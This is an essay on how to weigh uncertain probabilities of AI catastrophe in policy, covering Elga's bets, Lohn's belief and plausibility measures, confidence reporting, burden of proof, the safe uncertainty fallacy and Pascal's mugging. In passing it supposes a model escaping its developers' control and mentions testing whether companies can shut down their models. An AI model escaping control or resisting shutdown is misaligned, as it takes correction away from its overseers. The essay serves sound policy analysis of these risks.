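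The argument from unspecific evidence seems strong for AI catastrophe. The forum post *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that new data can fit an alarming theory and a reassuring one almost equally well, so people end up roughly where they started. It borrows partial identification from economics, where data sometimes narrow an answer to a range but can't fix a point within it. For example, about 10% of the researchers invited to the latest AI Impacts survey, from December 2024, replied, and 51% of those who replied gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If we assume nothing about the 90% who didn't reply, the share of all invited researchers who would give at least a 10% chance could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

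But a range can be too wide to use. If it runs from the sceptic's 0.1% to the pessimist's 90%, the alarming test result that moved those two to about 1% and 99% also widens the range, even though we have learned something important. A range also can't settle a decision when the threshold falls inside it. On many accounts, someone whose credence runs from 0.38% to 3% may vote either way in the middle row.

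### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) that a perfectly rational person would never have an imprecise credence. He imagines offering someone two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one immediately after the other. She knows about both in advance, cares only about money and learns nothing about the weather in between.

| | Rain | No rain |
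|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 |

If her probability of rain is a single number, she will accept at least one bet, because A is attractive below 60% and B above 40%. But suppose her credence is 10–80%. A is a bad bet at some probabilities in that range and B is a bad bet at others, so it seems reasonable for her to refuse either one. If she refuses both, she gives up a guaranteed $5. Elga thinks this is irrational, even though it doesn't guarantee a loss as a Dutch book does.

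She could avoid the problem by always betting as if her probability were 45%, the midpoint of her range. But then she would value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45, and she adopted the range because she thought the evidence couldn't support anything so exact. Alternatively, she could plan to accept B whenever she refuses A. Elga replies that B pays the same whether or not she was offered A. If she cares only about money, she can't be free to refuse B in one case and obliged to accept it in the other.

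Sarah Moss's *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) argues that cases like this actually support imprecise credences. On her account, a person with a credence of 10–80% has to act on some number in that range, but may act on a different one later. The woman who refuses both bets has changed her mind about which number to act on, as people do when they face hard choices. This is plausible if she wavers for a month, but less convincing if the bets come a minute apart and she could see the $5 from the start.

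Even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't help anyone who quotes a P(doom). He requires a sharp number but lets people with the same evidence have different ones, so he would allow both 0.1% and 90%. He also says that rules for acting on ranges may still suit people who aren't perfectly rational, including legislators. But his bets illustrate a mistake legislators could make. A parliament that is unsure of the risk might reject one bill because the risk could be low and another because it could be high, even though passing both would have left the country better off either way. It can avoid this by considering the bills together.

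### Belief and plausibility

Lohn proposes different quantities in his brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. He separates randomness from ignorance. When we roll an ordinary die, we know what is on the faces but not which one will come up, whereas he thinks that for AI catastrophe we mostly don't know what is on the faces.

His example is a die of which we have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The *Belief* that a star will come up is the strength of the evidence for it. We know that one of the six sides has a star, so the Belief is 1/6, or 17%. The *Plausibility* is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against a star. We know that two sides are blank, so the Plausibility is 4/6, or 67%. We might estimate the probability at 33%, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

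Lohn writes such an opinion as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and he calculates probability as C / (C + N).

He applies this to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 follow-up, using figures of 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the sceptics. A probability of 25% could come from [0.25, 0.75, 0], which describes someone who thinks they know the odds. It could also come from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which describes someone who knows almost nothing but has slightly more evidence against catastrophe than for it. The two groups could even agree on the evidence for catastrophe:

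| | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Concerned group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.85% |

In that case they would disagree only about the evidence *against* catastrophe and about how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't claim that they hold these views, since nobody asked them the extra questions, but the possibility is a good reason to ask.

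The table also shows a weakness in the method. The concerned group's 25% depends entirely on the ratio of two tiny numbers. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes is an equally simple rule, and it turns the same opinion into a probability of about 50%. The three numbers show how little the group knows, but they don't determine which probability to use.

Lohn then explains how to combine experts' estimates. If we consider an expert only 30% reliable, we can multiply their C and N by 0.3 and count the rest as ignorance. An estimate of 20% for catastrophe and 80% for no catastrophe then becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

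To combine estimates from two experts with independent evidence, we multiply their numbers. Suppose they give catastrophe 15% and 20%, and assign no weight to ignorance. They agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on its absence with weight 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Under Yager's rule, we count the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Under Dempster's rule, we discard it and rescale the rest, so Belief is 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%.

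If the experts are interpreting the *same* evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling. With two equally weighted experts, we multiply their values for C and take the square root, do the same for N and I, then rescale the three results to add up to 1.

Applying these rules to the XPT medians shows how much depends on the choice:

| What we assume about 0.38% and 3% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
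|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence, no ignorance | Yager | 0.011% | 3.4% |
| Independent evidence, no ignorance | Dempster | 0.012% | 0.012% |
| Same evidence, no ignorance | Logarithmic pooling | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Independent evidence, the rest is ignorance | Either Yager or Dempster | 3.4% | 100% |

The XPT participants spent months reading one another's arguments, so logarithmic pooling fits them best. Choosing Dempster's rule by mistake would give an answer about 90 times lower, because that rule counts each group as separate evidence that humanity will survive. Lohn calls the variety of results an important shortcoming. He also accepts that people have more practice estimating probabilities than the new quantities, which are still attempts "to quantify the unknowable".

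Plausibility could also mislead the public. It is close to 100% for almost anything we know little about, including Narayanan and Kapoor's hypothetical alien landing within ten years. Lohn expects that "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" may motivate more aggressive policy, but a headline calling AI extinction 99.85% plausible would reflect the group's ignorance more than the danger.

His practical advice is simpler than his mathematics and easier to accept. He thinks policymakers should keep asking for a probability, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe happening.

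### Reporting confidence beside the number

Jeffrey Friedman, who led the study of precision in geopolitical forecasts, and the economist Richard Zeckhauser suggest something similar without the new arithmetic. They advise analysts to state a probability and then explain how much confidence it deserves by describing the evidence behind it, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much the estimate might change with more information.

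Two identical probabilities can justify different actions. Suppose engineers give each of two dams a 5% chance of failing this year. One estimate is based on ten years of measurements, and the other on what an engineer saw while driving past that morning. The owner of the first dam should probably start repairs, while the owner of the second should pay for an inspection, because it could easily change the estimate to 0.1% or 40%.

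*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* recommends Friedman and Zeckhauser's paper and concludes that P(doom) does badly on two of its three tests, the evidence and the range of opinion. This is a fair reading. An AI expert who followed their advice might say, "My estimate is 3%, based mostly on judgement. A quarter of my colleagues say 0.25% or less and another quarter say 12% or more. I would double my estimate if a model escaped its developers' control and they took a month to stop it." A legislator could do far more with that statement than with a bare 3%. It also avoids the main difficulty with Lohn's rules, because nobody has to decide how to turn ignorance into a number.

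### Reasons the public can check

Better reporting might not satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, who think a government has to be able to explain a probability to the people it restricts. They consider this especially important when a policy imposes large burdens that fall much more heavily on some groups than others. Their example is a restriction on open AI models, which developers release for others to use and adapt. Many people and companies benefit from these models, and an official who could say only "experts think the risk is 3%" would offer them little reason to give the models up.

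That is partly persuasive, but the official may have reasons that don't depend on the 3%. A legislator could require companies to publish the kind of alignment plan that Hubinger says Anthropic still lacks before they train a superintelligent system. The reason would be that a company should be able to explain how it will control what it builds, and opponents can dispute that without checking anyone's forecast. Governments already regulate medicines similarly. The manufacturer has to show that a drug is acceptably safe, and the regulator doesn't first have to calculate the chance that an untested one will kill people.

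A restrictive policy needs reasons that the public can examine, but they needn't include a probability. Likelihood still matters implicitly. Nobody would demand a safety plan for a new spreadsheet, because nobody thinks a spreadsheet might cause a catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions, and they deliberately leave aside reasons why forecasts might be too low. One can object that companies may be endangering everyone else. If a firm wants to store explosives beside a school, the parents don't have to prove that an accident is likely. Letting the firm go ahead would also depend on the belief that the risk is acceptable, which reasonable people could reject.

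They could reply that everyone knows explosives are dangerous, whereas the danger from superintelligence is the point in dispute. This difference is real, and it suggests that neither side can win by assigning the burden of proof to the other. A better rule might be to ask for stronger evidence as a measure becomes more expensive and harder to reverse. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 units, a reporting requirement that costs 0.01 units and removes 1% of the risk is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%. A ban that costs 100 units and removes half the risk is worthwhile only above 20%. Both XPT medians are high enough to justify the reporting requirement, but a P(doom) of 10% is too low to justify the ban.

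Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that, because the risk is uncertain, governments should also make sure their policies help if it is high. The reader is right that these are different tests. A town that doesn't know whether its river will flood should clear its drains, which is worth doing anyway, but clear drains won't save it if the river rises by three metres.

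### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Some people treat uncertainty as reassuring. In its crudest form, the argument is that we have no idea what will happen, so everything will be fine. Scott Alexander calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a 2023 reply to the economist Tyler Cowen.

Cowen pointed out that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels. He called existential risk from AI a "distant possibility", like every other future anyone might imagine, and concluded that we should "take the plunge". In reply, Alexander asks us to imagine astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. Nobody would be comforted by having no idea what it was going to do.

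He then tries three ways of making Cowen's argument work:

- Perhaps humanity's survival so far gives us a low base rate. But we have no record of alien starships, and the base rate for AI depends on which past cases we count.
- Perhaps there are a hundred possible outcomes and extinction is only one of them, so it has a 1% chance. But then we could make ourselves safer by inventing another hundred harmless reasons for the aliens' visit.
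- Perhaps we should treat a danger as zero until somebody proves it. Alexander recalls experts who said early in 2020 that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people. Nobody had studied the question yet, and it turned out that the virus spread easily.

These replies rebut the conclusion that AI is safe, but they don't address Cowen's best point. He argued that it is easier to destroy than to create, and easier to describe destruction than how a complicated society adapts. Someone who spends years thinking about AI may therefore grow more pessimistic without learning anything. If so, that is a reason to suspect that high estimates are inflated, although it doesn't show how low the real risk is.

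The starship example doesn't support any particular figure either. Alexander put the risk of extinction from AI at 33% at the time. Our ignorance about the aliens doesn't justify that number, though it is a good reason not to say 0%.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* offers a useful question for people who dismiss the danger: do they think the risk is negligible, or do they think we should ignore it even though it isn't? Its writer, a philosopher, often can't tell which they mean. The first view is a claim about the world and needs evidence, just as Hubinger's claim does. The second is a claim about how to make decisions, and the best argument for it concerns cases where the possible loss is enormous.

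### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance that God exists makes belief the better bet, because the reward is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that people will reason the same way about existential risk. If the loss from extinction includes all possible future lives, it is so large that almost any probability makes preventing extinction the world's top priority. They add that even counting only the billions of people alive today leads to drastic conclusions. At a risk of 1%, a government that just multiplied probability by loss might consider stopping AI development.

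The threshold formula has this problem. If we value each of 8 billion lives at a modest $1 million, extinction would cost $8 quadrillion. A measure that cost $1 billion and removed a tenth of the risk would then be worth funding if the probability of extinction were above 1 in 800,000. Even if LeCun put the risk at 0.01%, he would have to support the measure. The formula was useful for losses of 1,000 lives because some estimates fell below the threshold. For extinction, almost no estimates except zero do.

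If the possible loss is large enough, invented probabilities can justify almost any policy, including opposite ones. Suppose one person claims that a ban on large models would reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million, and another claims that it would increase the risk by two in a million by driving research into secret laboratories. If both place the same very large value on avoiding extinction, each change in risk is worth billions of dollars, and nobody has evidence to show which claim is right.

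People who worry about AI usually reply that their argument isn't a Pascal's mugging, in which somebody uses a vast stake to make a tiny probability seem decisive. They put P(doom) at 10% or 20%, and nobody calls it Pascalian to protect a house against a 10% chance of fire. But Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, points out that the relevant probability is that of a particular action preventing the catastrophe, which can be tiny even when the catastrophe is likely. Someone with a P(doom) of 20% who gives $100 to a safety charity might have a one in a trillion chance of preventing the catastrophe.

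A government is usually in a better position than the donor. If the risk is 3% and a law would remove a tenth of it, the law lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points, which is worth taking seriously even without astronomical stakes. But "a tenth" is often as much of a guess as the 3%, and people argue about it far less. A legislator who can't verify either number can still ask for evidence that the measure would lower the risk at all. If a law required companies to be able to shut down their models, for example, inspectors could start by testing a shutdown.
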